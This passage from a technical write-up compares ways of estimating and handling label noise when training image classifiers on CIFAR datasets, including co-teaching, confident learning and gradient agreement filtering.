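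These experiments used only pretrained networks, so it is unclear whether the audit works on networks trained from scratch, which most of the CIFAR experiments on gradient methods used. Pretrained features already separate many of the classes, which probably keeps the patterns of mislabelled images close to those of their true class.

Symmetric noise never exceeded 60% in the main experiments or the appendix. At that rate, most examples in each class average have the wrong label, and the second pass becomes essential. Two epochs into training on CIFAR-10 with 58% wrong labels, counting the examples with a negative fit under their given label gave an estimate of only 4%, while the full audit gave 59%. The class averages should keep some information up to the identifiability limit of 90%, but they become more alike as the noise rises, and nobody has shown up to what noise rate the audit works.

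### Using an estimated noise rate

Underestimating the noise rate can weaken a method that depends on the estimate. Co-teaching keeps a share 1−η of each batch, where η is the noise rate the user supplies. In the CIFAR-100N sample, where 41.3% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 128 contains about 75 correct labels. The table shows how many examples co-teaching would keep with each estimate, and how many of those would have wrong labels even if it ranked every example perfectly.

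| Source of the estimate | Estimated rate | Examples kept | Wrong labels among them, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after 2 epochs | 40.3% | 76 | 1 |
| Confident learning | 34.7% | 84 | 9 |
| Audit after 40 epochs | 19.2% | 103 | 28 |

For someone who trains their own network, the early estimate is the best of the three. It isn't reliable everywhere, because a network's predictions also differ from correct labels that it hasn't yet learned. After two epochs on clean CIFAR-100, the audit flagged 9% of the labels. On a set of only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 5.2% wrong labels, the network's predictions differed from 27% of the labels.

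Overestimating the noise rate is also harmful. In Kröber and colleagues' experiments, two of the three methods overestimated the noise when the true rate was 70%, and sometimes kept less than a tenth of the training set. The networks then overfitted the remaining data. Confident learning tended to underestimate high noise rates, which left more wrong labels in the data but harmed test accuracy less.

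Some methods do not need to know the noise rate. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe each example by up to three numbers: how often its nearest neighbours have a different label, how far its features lie from the nearest cluster centre, and how large its prediction error was during training. They then fit two overlapping clusters to these numbers and remove the examples in the noisier one. The method also needs no hand-set threshold, but they tested it only on symmetric noise between 5 and 40%. The two clusters may separate less well when errors concentrate on similar classes or when most labels are wrong.

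Gradient agreement filtering doesn't need the noise rate, but it does need a threshold. With microbatches of 100, the same threshold worked best for symmetric noise and for the human labelling errors in CIFAR-100N, which is encouraging for cases where the noise is unknown. However, Chaubard and colleagues chose it using validation data. A user without clean labels would have to use noisy validation labels, and might choose the wrong threshold if those labels contain the same annotator mistakes as the training set.

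Even a user who knows the noise rate accurately can't judge how hard the problem is, because that also depends on how the errors are distributed. With ten classes and 60% noise, the right label is still six times as common as any wrong one if the errors are spread evenly, but it is in the minority if they all go to one class. Kröber and colleagues found that concentrated errors made wrong labels harder to identify but hardly affected the estimates of the overall rate. A method can thus estimate the noise rate correctly and still remove correctly labelled examples. Confident learning's counts for each pair of classes could reveal the concentration, but they depend on networks trained on the same noisy labels, which may have learned the most common mistakes.
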